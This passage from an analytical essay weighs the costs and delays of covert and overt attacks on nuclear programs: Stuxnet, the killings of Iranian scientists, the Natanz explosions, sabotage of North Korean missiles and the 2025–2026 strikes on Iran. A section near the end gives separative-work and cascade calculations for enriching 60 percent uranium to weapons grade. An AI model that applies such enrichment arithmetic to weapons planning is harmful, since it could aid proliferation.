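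The largest figure comes from the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, which reported in January 2024 that Stuxnet had cost $1 billion. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian* reports that Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time of the operation, told one of the newspaper's sources that it cost $1 billion to $2 billion. Hayden was in a position to know, but a secondhand remark is weak evidence, and it is unclear which costs he included.

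Several security experts doubted the $1 billion figure. Mikko Hypponen of the Finnish company WithSecure accepted a cost of "dozens of millions" but not a billion, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Dutch engineer planted billion-dollar Stuxnet malware at Iran nuclear site*. In *Stuxnet*, Cluley finds the figure hard to take seriously unless someone explains how it was calculated. At Malone's rates, $1 billion would pay for more than 2,000 people for four years.

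Other parts of the newspaper's story are also in dispute. It reported that a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, had carried the malware into Natanz in a water pump, but in 2019 it had credited an unnamed Iranian. Langner pointed out that a water pump cannot hold a copy of Stuxnet. According to Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024), the newspaper also put the setback at "several years", much longer than the production figures support. These problems don't disprove the reported price, but they are a reason to treat it with caution.

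The low figures may be for the malware alone and the high ones for a wider operation. Costin Raiu, the former research director of the security company Kaspersky, reportedly put the creation of Stuxnet at $20 million in 2005 dollars and the whole operation at $1 billion. The only source here for his estimate is a reader's comment under Cluley's article, so it is not much firmer than Hayden's remark, but the distinction makes sense. According to The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction*, intelligence sources in the documentary *Zero Days* described Stuxnet as a small part of Nitro Zeus, a much wider plan to shut down Iran by cyberattack, which cost "hundreds of millions, maybe billions". Somebody who heard a figure for the wider effort could easily have mistaken it for the cost of the malware.

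*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier 2013) quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, mostly in the early version that raised the gas pressure. If he is right, more than a quarter of the development money went into a version that may not have broken any centrifuges, and an attacker who didn't mind discovery could have written something equally destructive for less than half the cost.

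### The cost set against the damage

If Stuxnet destroyed 1,000 centrifuges and each cost $20,000 to replace, the price Malone uses, replacing them would have cost $20 million. The table divides each estimate of the attackers' cost by that amount, and then by $270 million, a rough published estimate of what the Natanz plant cost to build. (Ahmadinejad's figure for Iran's yearly nuclear budget happens to be the same.) The last column assumes a delay of three months.

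| Estimate | Attackers' cost, $ million | Destruction-to-construction ratio | Share of the cost of Natanz | Cost per month of delay, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malone | 4.7 | 0.24 | 1.7% | 1.6 |
| Langner, 2011 | 10 | 0.5 | 3.7% | 3.3 |
| Raiu, code only | 20 | 1 | 7.4% | 6.7 |
| Slayton | 100–900 | 5–45 | 37–330% | 33–300 |
| De Volkskrant | 1,000 | 50 | 370% | 330 |

The damage is uncertain too, though much less so than the cost. At the plant's usual failure rate, about 200 of the 1,000 centrifuges would have broken anyway. Leaving them out reduces the damage to $16 million and raises every ratio of cost to damage by a quarter. Langner adds that outsiders don't know how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so it may have broken fewer still. But Iran had to smuggle in some materials, so each centrifuge may have cost it more than $20,000. At $40,000 each, the ratios would halve.

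Destruction was cheaper than construction if the attackers spent less than about $20 million. At Malone's rates, that would pay for 43 people for four years. A team of that size could probably have written and tested the malware, but it is hard to believe that it could also have done all the spying for two governments, recruited someone with access to the plant and run the operation. The ratio of attack cost to construction cost was therefore probably around 1 for the code alone and well above 1 for the whole operation. A ratio of 5 or 10 seems more likely than 50, because the evidence that the operation cost a billion dollars is so poor.

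Natanz was only part of Iran's nuclear program. Malone's average for the whole program is $440 million a year. If that is right, Stuxnet cost its makers the equivalent of 0.3 percent of Iran's spending over four years by Malone's estimate, 1 percent by Raiu's and 57 percent by de Volkskrant's.

Estimates of the cost per month of delay vary even more than estimates of the total cost, because the sources also disagree about how long the delay lasted. Langner's $10 million and two years come to about $0.4 million a month. De Volkskrant's $1 billion and Slayton's three months come to at least $330 million a month, about 800 times as much. If Stuxnet did not delay the stockpile at all, which is possible given the production figures, there is no cost per month to calculate.

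### Reuse and escape

Some of the money paid for tools and intelligence that the attackers could use again. Stuxnet shares features with two spying programs, Duqu and Flame, which suggests that all three belonged to one campaign, according to Morton's chapter in *A Fierce Domain Stuxnet*. If half of a $20 million development cost went into tools that served all three equally, Stuxnet's own share would be $13.3 million, and its ratio would fall from 1 to about 0.7. The cost of intelligence is even harder to divide. An agent who described the pipes at Natanz could also report how fast Iran was enriching uranium, which both governments would have wanted to know anyway.

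The part of the code that attacked centrifuges was much less useful elsewhere. Cluley notes that many people believe the United States later tried a version of it on North Korea's nuclear program. North Korea was an unusually suitable target because, like Iran, it had bought from Khan. Attacking a power station or a chemical plant would have required new code and new spying.

Stuxnet lost much of its remaining usefulness when it was discovered in 2010. Once researchers had published their analyses, software companies could fix the four flaws it exploited and antivirus programs could recognize the code. Replacing the flaws might have cost only $400,000 at Bellovin's price. The loss of surprise probably mattered more, since Iranian engineers who had been blaming bad parts now knew to check the controllers.

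Stuxnet also spread far beyond Natanz, infecting hundreds of thousands of devices, according to SecurityWeek. On computers without the right Siemens equipment, the malware only copied itself, so the main harm was the work of removing it. If removal cost $100 for each of 200,000 computers, the total was $20 million, as much as the centrifuges. Other people paid most of this, so it is not counted in the attackers' cost.

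The Cato Institute warns that a target can copy escaped code and use it against others. Copying the code would save an attacker some work, particularly in figuring out how to reprogram a controller while its operators see normal readings, and the attacker could save more by not trying to hide. But the attacker would still have to learn how the new target's machinery works. If Slayton is right that this is the expensive part, the escaped code made the next attack only moderately cheaper.

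Retaliation may have cost more. Slayton thinks Stuxnet probably made Iran more determined to enrich uranium and encouraged it to develop cyberattacks. The Times of Israel describes a later attack on the online services of US banks, which affected millions of customers, as a message from Tehran that it could respond in kind. Iran might have developed this ability anyway, and an article in War on the Rocks advises skepticism towards anyone who claims to know whether a cyber operation caused such a backlash. The Netherlands had a smaller problem after de Volkskrant's article, when the Dutch argued over how much their intelligence services had known and whether they had properly informed ministers and parliament, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation*. Nobody has estimated any of these costs, but every $20 million of losses to the attackers would add 1 to Stuxnet's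 ratio.

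## Killings, explosions and cyberattacks, 2010–2021

In January 2010, while Stuxnet was still active at Natanz, a bomb on a parked motorcycle killed Masoud Alimohammadi, a physicist at the University of Tehran. Over the next eleven years, attackers killed at least four more Iranian scientists, wrecked a hall where Iran assembled centrifuges and cut the power to its main enrichment plant. Most accounts blame Israel. During the same period, the United States reportedly tried to make North Korean missile tests fail.

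### Scientists killed, 2010–2012

In November 2010, two bombings on the same day killed the nuclear scientist Majid Shahriari and wounded another, Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani. Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011. In January 2012, two men on a motorbike stuck a magnetic bomb to the car of Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, deputy director of the main enrichment plant, killing him and his driver, according to *War by any other name* in Maclean's.

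Mother Jones' *Iran Covert War Timeline* (2012) counts five scientists killed since 2007, including one whose death Iran had blamed on gas fumes. An Israeli intelligence official told Der Spiegel that the Mossad killed Rezaeinejad. American officials said that Israel was working with the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group, and that the Obama administration knew but took no part. Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, called the killings illegal.

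Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months the killings delayed Iran's program. Enrichment kept growing, from 31 cascades in use at Natanz in February 2011 to 52 a year later. This growth is weak evidence about the killings' effect, because Roshan died only weeks before the second count and the other scientists killed probably mattered more to research than to running centrifuges. If Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003, there was no active weapons schedule to delay.

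The killings may also have worked by frightening other scientists. Horschig, in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, writes that this is partly why the Mossad kills scientists, and the journalist Ronen Bergman reports that some scientists asked to move to civilian work. But Abbasi-Davani, who survived, became head of Iran's atomic energy organization within three months. In 2012 he accused the IAEA of harboring "terrorists and saboteurs". Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets*, had warned that assassinations could hinder inspectors, provoke retaliation and make a diplomatic solution less likely. A month after Roshan's death, a bomb in New Delhi wounded an Israeli diplomat's wife. Israel blamed Iran, which denied it.

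### The 2015 agreement as a yardstick

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. It removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and agreed to enrich no further than 3.67 percent. Breakout time rose from two or three months to about a year. The main limits on centrifuges were supposed to last ten years, and those on enrichment level and stockpile fifteen.

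The agreement took effect in January 2016, and Iran kept to the main limits until July 2019. So for about three and a half years, the agreement added nine or ten months to the breakout time, which is extra warning rather than delay.

The agreement's cost is harder to state. The US Treasury estimated that Iran would gain the use of about $50 billion in frozen money, and it could also sell more oil. Counting the full $50 billion as a cost gives about $1.2 billion for each month that the limits held, or $0.4 billion a month if they had lasted ten years. But the money already belonged to Iran, so releasing it cost American taxpayers very little. Critics worried more about what Iran would do with it, such as paying allied militias.

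President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran waited about a year, then began to break the limits step by step. By early 2021 American officials put the breakout time at three or four months. Horschig blames the renewed sanctions for the acceleration, and that explanation fits the order of events well.

Sabotage may have helped bring about the agreement. David Sanger of The New York Times argues in *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?*, an article carried by the Belfer Center, that covert action set the program back "repeatedly, if briefly" and convinced Iran's elite that outsiders knew its secrets. RAND, an American research organization, had earlier found that almost a decade of economic, diplomatic and military pressure had produced little progress. Iran expanded its program despite the sabotage, and had some 19,000 centrifuges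 installed by the time it signed.

In *The Covert War against Iran's Nuclear Program*, the political scientist Richard Maher (2012) called covert action "increasingly ineffective, self-defeating, and counterproductive" and predicted that it would make compromise harder. Iran did compromise three years later, but that doesn't prove that sabotage helped, because the known killings had stopped in 2012 and sanctions had more than halved Iran's oil exports.

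In a later, peer-reviewed article, Maher examines three possible effects of covert action: delaying or disrupting the program, strengthening the American bargaining position, and helping to make Iran's leaders accept limits. He allows that covert action can count as a success even if a program grows, since Iran might have had more centrifuges and uranium without it. The other two effects are even harder to measure, because sanctions and the threat of bombing were pushing Iran in the same direction.

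The article also draws on research finding that coercion works better when the demand is small, and that the threat behind it has to be credible. Maher thinks Israel's threats were probably less credible than American ones, because Israel lacked the same means to destroy Iran's nuclear plants. The 2015 agreement fits this account, since it let Iran keep enriching uranium. In 2018 the United States demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether, so by the same reasoning the attacks of 2020 and 2021 were much less likely to win a concession.

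A count of cyber operations supports the idea that sabotage rarely wins concessions by itself. The Cato Institute reports that only 11 of 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 produced even a temporary political concession. In all 11 cases the attacker also used other means, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats.

### The centrifuge assembly hall, July 2020

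In January 2018 Mossad agents stole tens of thousands of documents from Iran's nuclear archive in Tehran, according to The Iran Primer's *Israeli Sabotage of Iran’s Nuclear Program*. *Israel’s Covert War on Iran’s Nuclear Program Is Impressive* (Adesnik 2023) says the documents guided the sabotage that began two years later. If so, the cost of the later attacks includes part of the cost of the theft.

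On July 2, 2020, an explosion destroyed much of a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges, which enrich uranium faster than the IR-1. *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz* (Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, 2020) judged from satellite images that the main hall, where workers assembled the rotors, was probably damaged beyond repair. *Iran Admits Serious Damage to Natanz Nuclear Site, Setting Back Program* (Fassihi, Pérez-Peña and Bergman, 2020) reported that Iran also lost precision measuring equipment. An Iranian outlet with government ties called the explosion a deliberate attack. The Institute for Science and International Security did not rule out an accident, according to the Iran Times (2020).

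The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2020) reported that Iranian officials expected a delay of several months in making advanced centrifuges, while outside experts expected one or two years. The longest estimates were for when Iran could bring thousands of these centrifuges into use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Iran Suffer a Nuclear Setback* points out that Iran also made centrifuges elsewhere. In The Strategist's *What caused the explosion at a nuclear facility in central Iran*, the analyst Jeffrey Lewis put the likely setback at a few months. Other experts feared that the attack would encourage Iran to work in secret.

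The five or six years it took to finish the building are a poor guide to how long the explosion delayed Iran. The Arms Control Association notes that the building was running below capacity because of the 2015 agreement, and that the explosion missed the halls where Iran enriched uranium. The Washington Institute's *Iran Nuclear Watchdog Report Suggests Impact of Suspected Israeli Sabotage* suggests that assembly may have just recovered by April 2021, nine months after the explosion.

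Inspectors' counts of centrifuges don't establish how long the delay was. At the end of March 2021 Iran was using 870 advanced centrifuges in the main plant at Natanz, the International Crisis Group reports, but some of these had been in storage since before the explosion. That August, Iran still had not begun to install five more planned cascades of advanced machines. If a shortage of new centrifuges was the reason, the delay may have been well over nine months. The effect on uranium production was much smaller, because the plant still relied mainly on IR-1s.

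### The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

In November 2020 attackers ambushed and killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh on a road east of Tehran. He had led Iran's nuclear weapons work before 2003. The New York Times later reported that the attackers used a remote-controlled machine gun mounted on a pickup truck.

The Washington Institute calls his death a significant setback. But the State Department had concluded that Iran was not doing key weapons design work in 2019, so his death probably did not delay any scheduled work. Iran did lose the person best placed to restart that work, though he was probably replaceable to some extent. According to the Arms Control Association, the State Department suspected that Iran had kept files and staff from the old program to preserve its expertise.

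Iran's parliament responded to the killing within a week by passing a law that required enrichment to 20 percent and an end to extra inspections. In July, members had already approved a plan to limit inspections, and President Hassan Rouhani opposed the new law, so the killing probably helped its supporters win an existing argument. Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and ended the extra inspections in February. By the end of August it had 84 kilograms of 20 percent uranium in gas form. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 20 percent, so this brought Iran much closer to having enough material for a bomb.

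### The power failure at Natanz, April 2021

On April 11, 2021, an explosion destroyed the power system that supplied the underground centrifuges at Natanz. A sudden loss of power can break centrifuges as they slow down.

Unnamed American and Israeli intelligence officials expected Iran to need at least nine months to restore production (Fassihi, Gladstone and Bergman, 2021, *Blackout Hits Iran Nuclear Site in What Appears to Be Israeli Sabotage*). Janes reported that Iranian officials denied the damage was that severe. The table shows how many cascades Iran was feeding with uranium at the main plant.

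| Type of centrifuge | March 31, 2021 | Late May 2021 | August 25, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 30 | 15 | 29 |
| IR-2m (advanced) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| IR-4 (advanced) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 35 | 20 | 36 |

The Institute for Science and International Security concluded from the May figures, in its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021), that the attack had apparently destroyed half of the IR-1 and IR-2m cascades. Yet within four and a half months of the explosion, Iran was feeding uranium into slightly more cascades than before. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021) infer that Iran had enough spare centrifuges to replace those it had lost. The 2015 agreement had left it with thousands of IR-1s in storage.

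The attack may also have broken fewer machines than the Institute thought, since an idle cascade may need only a power supply. The inspectors could have checked by counting the centrifuges Iran took out of storage, but Iran had stopped sharing that information in February.

The plant lost far less than nine months' production. With 20 cascades running instead of 36, it was working at about 56 percent of capacity. If it had stayed at that level until August 25, it would have lost two months' output, but if it recovered steadily, it lost about one. This estimate treats all cascades as equal and ignores the first days, when the plant may have produced nothing, but neither simplification should change the result much.

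Iran's total stock of enriched uranium grew by 273 kilograms in the quarter that included the attack, compared with 525 in the quarter before. Janes' *IAEA estimates Iran's enriched uranium stockpile despite challenges* notes that some of the difference may be because Iran used low-enriched uranium to make material enriched to higher levels. Security checks also slowed the work. An intelligence official told The New York Times that Iran was searching the site for listening devices and checking workers' backgrounds, according to The Times of Israel's *Post-blast security measures at Natanz slowing down enrichment* (2021).

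The cost of the operation is not public. If all 18 idle cascades of IR-1s and IR-2ms were beyond repair, Iran lost about 3,050 centrifuges. Replacing them would have cost about $60 million at $20,000 each, the price used for Stuxnet. The same sum would pay for about 130 people for four years at the rates in Malone's study of Stuxnet. Getting a bomb to a power system probably took fewer people than that, so the attack probably cost less than replacing the centrifuges, unlike Stuxnet. If the attackers spent $30 million, each month of lost output cost them $15 million to $30 million.

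### Enrichment to 60 percent and the move underground

Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, as AFP's *Iran tells UN agency it will start enriching uranium to 60%* (2021) reported. It began doing so within the week, in a smaller, above-ground plant at Natanz. For every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, going from 20 percent to weapons grade, about 90 percent, means removing roughly 27 more atoms, and 23 of those are gone by 60 percent.

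World Nuclear News' *Iran begins enriching uranium to 60%* reported that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said the uranium would improve the production of medical isotopes. Rouhani presented the decision as an answer to the attack. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had already said in February that Iran might go to 60 percent if it needed to, so the attack better explains the timing of the decision than the idea of enriching to that level. Iran was also in talks about restoring the 2015 agreement and may have wanted to regain the bargaining power it had lost with its centrifuges.

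The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in June 2021 that breakout would take at least 2.3 months, compared with 1.75 months without the attack. The Institute describes this as one month longer, but its two figures differ by about two weeks. By September its estimate had fallen to one month, because Iran had restored its centrifuges and had larger stocks of uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The attack's gain therefore lasted less than five months. By comparison, the 2015 agreement had added nine or ten months to the breakout time for three and a half years.

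At first Iran made the 60 percent uranium slowly. By the end of August 2021 it had 10 kilograms, a quarter of what Albright and colleagues think a bomb would need. The stock that inspectors could no longer verify in 2026 was 440.9 kilograms, about 11 times what a bomb would need by that estimate. One explosion can't be blamed for all of this, because Iran could have stopped at any time in the following years. But if the attack brought forward the decision to enrich to 60 percent by even a few months, Iran may have gained more time from it than it lost from the broken centrifuges.

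Iran also protected its factories better. It began building a new centrifuge assembly plant in a tunnel near Natanz after the explosion of July 2020. In June 2021 attackers, reportedly using a drone, hit a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran later moved that work to Isfahan and then to Natanz.

The attack at Karaj also destroyed one IAEA camera and badly damaged another. When Iran handed over the remains, the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. Albright and colleagues warned of serious gaps in the record of how many centrifuges Iran was making. These gaps worked against the attackers, who could no longer be sure how many machines Iran had or where it had put them.

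### North Korean missile tests, 2014–2017

In March 2017 The New York Times reported that three years earlier President Barack Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korean missile tests. American officers called this approach "left of launch", because it comes before liftoff on a timeline drawn from left to right. The Cato Institute writes that the operations targeted command, telemetry and guidance systems before or during a launch. The United States has never publicly claimed responsibility for the failure of any particular test.

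The main evidence that the United States sabotaged North Korean missiles is the record of the Musudan, which was meant to reach the American base on Guam. North Korea launched eight in 2016 and seven failed. Its older short-range Scuds did much better in the same period, and three launched together that September all flew successfully. The Scuds' success suggests that the United States could not spoil launches at will, though it might have tampered only with imported parts for newer missiles.

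Ordinary engineering faults explain the Musudan failures at least as well as sabotage does. North Korea had put the missile into service without any known flight test. In 2016 it launched four between mid-April and the end of May, which left little time to find out what had gone wrong. New rockets often fail anyway. Vanguard, an early American satellite launcher, failed in 8 of its 11 attempts between 1957 and 1959 without being sabotaged.

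If the Musudan had the same chance of failure as Vanguard, at least seven of eight launches would fail about 31 percent of the time. At a 50 percent chance of failure, that would happen less than 4 percent of the time. Both calculations treat the launches as independent, but one uncorrected fault can ruin a whole series, which makes a long run of failures much more likely. The failure rate therefore can't show whether sabotage was involved.

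In 2017 North Korea switched to missiles with a different engine. The first, the Hwasong-12, apparently failed three times in April before flying successfully on May 14. North Korea tested an intercontinental missile on July 4 and again on July 28. That month, the US Defense Intelligence Agency reportedly moved its forecast for a reliable North Korean intercontinental missile from 2020 to 2018. On November 29 North Korea launched a larger missile that climbed to almost 4,500 kilometers and could probably have reached anywhere in the United States on a normal trajectory, at least with a light warhead.

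Sabotage could have delayed North Korea's first working missile of the Musudan's range by about 13 months at most. This estimate assumes that sabotage, rather than ordinary faults, caused every Musudan failure, and that the missile would otherwise have worked on its first launch in April 2016. It also ignores the one Musudan that flew well in June 2016, so the true delay was probably shorter. The intercontinental missile may not have been delayed at all. The failures may even have helped North Korea by persuading its engineers to give up on a bad design sooner.

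Publicity probably made further sabotage less useful. Engineers who blame a failure on their own design may abandon a good missile, but if they suspect sabotage, they can keep the design and check the parts. In late 2016, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, reportedly ordered an investigation into possible American sabotage. A few months later, his government could read about the program in an American newspaper.

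## The strikes on Iran of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, four years after an explosion cut the power at Natanz, Israel and the United States openly bombed the plant during a twelve-day war. They bombed it again in a second war, which began in February 2026 and had not ended by late November. Both campaigns were strikes rather than sabotage, although Israel also had covert teams on the ground. The strikes destroyed far more of Iran's program than nearly two decades of sabotage had, at a far higher cost. Analysts still disagree about how much they delayed an Iranian bomb.

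### The twelve-day war

Before the attack, Iran had about 22,000 centrifuges, according to David Albright in Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026). It was enriching uranium at three plants. Its stock included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and some 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels.

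Israel attacked on June 13. It bombed Natanz, hit missile launchers, and killed senior officers and more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists, the Arms Control Association reports. Covert attackers had killed about five scientists in the previous fifteen years. Israeli officials said afterwards that Mossad teams had smuggled drones and guided weapons into Iran and used them against air defenses and missile launchers in the first hours. Those teams mainly cleared the way for aircraft, so we don't know what they would have achieved alone.

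Israel had no bomb that could reach the enrichment plant at Fordow, deep inside a mountain, but the United States did. On June 22, American bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs, most of them on Fordow, and the Navy fired more than two dozen cruise missiles. More than 125 American aircraft took part, as Benson (2025) reported in *Pentagon*. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed. Iran counted more than 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

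### The second war

The war of 2026 had wider aims. President Trump and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu both hoped that Iran's regime would fall. In January Trump told Iranian protesters that help was on its way. According to *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026), Netanyahu then offered him a plan, and in February Israeli military intelligence saw a chance to kill Iran's leaders within minutes. The attack on February 28 killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, but his son Mojtaba succeeded him and the regime survived.

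American forces hit about 13,500 targets and flew nearly 36,000 combat sorties in the main phase, according to US Central Command figures in Head Topics' *ترامپ*, a Persian news page. Few of those targets were nuclear. The Americans concentrated on conventional forces, leaders and arms factories, while Israel bombed several nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in late March.

A truce on April 7 ended the heaviest fighting, but Iran kept restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. In June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding. American officials said the deal would end enrichment and destroy the uranium stocks, but Ben-Yishai described Iran's promises as vague and nonbinding. By September, fighting had escalated again. Ynet reported that American intelligence agencies thought Iran had become more confident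 in its own strength and in the limits of American pressure.

In mid-November the United States struck Qeshm Island, in the strait, after Iran attacked American forces in Bahrain. Iran refused to discuss its nuclear program unless Washington lifted the blockade and accepted six other conditions, according to CBS News' *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say*. On November 24, Israel National News' *Israeli Assessment* reported that Israeli officials thought Trump might resume the strikes in early 2027 and were considering further damage to the nuclear program as one aim.

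### The estimates in order

The Defense Intelligence Agency finished its first assessment two days after the American strikes, and the assessment leaked the next day. The agency thought the strikes had set the program back only a few months. Price and Jalonick (2025) reported in *New U.S. intelligence report suggests Iran’s nuclear program only set back* that the agency believed the centrifuges were largely intact and that the bombs had collapsed Fordow's entrance without destroying the halls below. The Washington Examiner's *US strikes only set Iranian nuclear program back by months, intelligence suggests* puts the setback at less than six months. According to The Irish Times' *US intelligence report says strikes on Iran did not destroy two nuclear* (2025), the agency was estimating how soon Iran could restart its existing equipment.

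Trump's officials called the assessment low confidence and said that later intelligence had overtaken it. That is plausible, since the assessment was made in two days, mostly from overhead observation, and concerned halls under a mountain. But the official estimate that replaced it was no easier to check. On July 2, the Pentagon's spokesman announced a setback of one to two years but gave no evidence, as The Algemeiner's *Iranian Nuclear Program Degraded by Up to Two Years, Pentagon Says* (2025) notes. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission had already claimed a setback of "many years". Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching again within months.

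American intelligence agencies used a different measure that summer, the time Iran would need to build one bomb, and raised their estimate to between nine months and a year. The renewed war had not changed this estimate by May 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. The story gives two reasons, that the Americans had mostly bombed non-nuclear targets and that the June 2025 strikes had left few major nuclear targets that could be destroyed easily and safely.

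Estimates from outside the American government are mostly longer. Ben-Yishai, an Israeli military commentator, wrote in June 2026 that the program had lost three to five years, citing experts who declined to be named. A few days later Albright said that Iran would need at least a year even to try to build a bomb, and might fail. The newest estimate comes from Ephraim Asculai, who worked at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission for more than forty years. In an interview in *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), he doubted that the damage would delay the program by more than "another two or three years".

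| Date | Who | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | A few months' delay | Restarting surviving equipment |
| June 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" of delay | Ability to build weapons |
| June 2025 | Grossi | Months until enrichment resumes | Some enrichment, at any scale |
| July 2025 | Pentagon | One to two years' delay | "The program", undefined |
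| Summer 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | American intelligence agencies | Nine months to a year, up from three to six months | Time to one bomb after a decision |
| June 2026 | Anonymous Israeli experts | Three to five years' delay | The program as a whole |
| June 2026 | Albright | At least a year | An attempt at one bomb |
| November 2026 | Asculai | Perhaps no more than two or three further years | Rebuilding the program |

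Most of these figures are compatible, since building one crude bomb takes much less time than replacing 22,000 centrifuges. The exception is the first assessment, which conflicts with later ones about what damage the strikes did.

### Machines

Albright says that "the centrifuge program as it was no longer exists". He says the strikes destroyed most of the 22,000 centrifuges and that Iran was not enriching any uranium in June 2026. The Defense Intelligence Agency had thought a year earlier that the centrifuges were largely intact, but Albright's view fits the later evidence better. By May 2026 Reuters was reporting that the attacks had destroyed or badly damaged all three plants, and no one has shown that Iran has resumed enrichment since. The loss of power alone could have broken centrifuges that no bomb hit, as at Natanz in 2021.

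Counting broken centrifuges exaggerates the delay to a first bomb, because Iran would need few centrifuges to enrich uranium from 60 percent to 90 percent. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Producing 25 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent from natural uranium takes about 4,800 units if the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Producing the same amount from 44 kilograms at 60 percent takes only about 56 units if the waste contains 20 percent.

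If an advanced Iranian centrifuge does 5 units of enrichment work a year, a cascade of 170 would do 850. That cascade would need more than five and a half years to produce the material for a bomb from natural uranium, but only about 24 days from the 60 percent stock. A real cascade wastes some of its work, and a hidden one might take twice as long. But 170 machines are less than 1 percent of what Iran had, so the strikes could have destroyed 99 percent of the centrifuges and still left enough to turn the 60 percent stock into material for a bomb.

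Iran may well have that many centrifuges. The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021, so nobody outside Iran knows how many were in storage when the bombs fell. But installing a cascade and its power supply and piping in a new place takes skilled staff and perhaps months, and Iran would have to do it without Israel or the United States noticing.

### Material

A large part of the 60 percent uranium almost certainly survived. Iran keeps most of it as a gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which a few trucks could carry. In Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), the Institute for Science and International Security estimates that 265 to 287 kilograms are at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, which would leave at least 74 at Natanz. The IAEA thought that about half of the total was in tunnels at Isfahan, somewhat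 less than the Institute's figure, but it has not been able to check.

The surviving uranium's value to Iran depends on whether Iran can reach it. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iran can still get to the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening. Removing the cylinders would be risky because the site is under constant surveillance, but an attacker who spotted the activity would have to act quickly and might still not reach the tunnels. General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, told senators in June 2025 that the United States could not destroy the deepest parts of the site from the air, according to a CNN report that the Arms Control Association cites. In spring 2026, American officials considered sending troops to seize the uranium instead.

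Vice President JD Vance defended the 2025 strikes by saying they aimed to bury the uranium and stop Iran from enriching it further. That aim is reasonable if the uranium stays buried, but it makes part of the delay depend on watching the entrances for as long as the uranium is there.

### People and know-how

Killing scientists may have delayed a first bomb more than destroying centrifuges did, because by 2025 the time needed to build one depended on work on the weapon itself rather than on enrichment. Earlier sabotage had mostly hit centrifuges.

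The strikes also destroyed a plant at Isfahan for making uranium metal, which is likely to delay Iran by months, not years. Iran must convert its uranium gas to metal to build a bomb, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued the next day that the location of the gas was now irrelevant because Iran "can't do a nuclear weapon without a conversion facility". But one bomb needs only tens of kilograms of metal, which a small hidden workshop could probably make.

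Albright thinks the deaths have made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. He told Reuters that bombs cannot destroy knowledge but that "know-how certainly can be destroyed", meaning practical skill gained through repetition. Asculai thinks Iran still has all the people and knowledge it needs and most, if not all, of the equipment. Asculai may be right about a program as large as Iran's, which trained engineers for decades. But a much smaller group always did the weapons design, and if Iran halted that work in 2003, many of those with direct experience were already old or retired. Neither man has published a count of who is left, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

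The delay caused by lost skill is also hard to measure in months. An inexperienced team might finish on time but build a bomb that fails, and a government that has never tested one would not know it was defective. This is probably why Albright gives both a minimum time and a warning that the attempt might not succeed, while the intelligence estimate gives only a time.

### Inspections

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. Iran then passed a law that barred cooperation until the country received guarantees for its plants and scientists. By November 2026, inspectors had visited none of the bombed sites, only the power reactor at Bushehr. The IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, The Business Times reports. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according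 to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The inspectors are increasingly worried about the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the war. They were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked, and they still do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains any uranium, according to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Iran has also been building a deep underground site near Natanz, called Pickaxe Mountain, which had not been attacked when Albright spoke in June.

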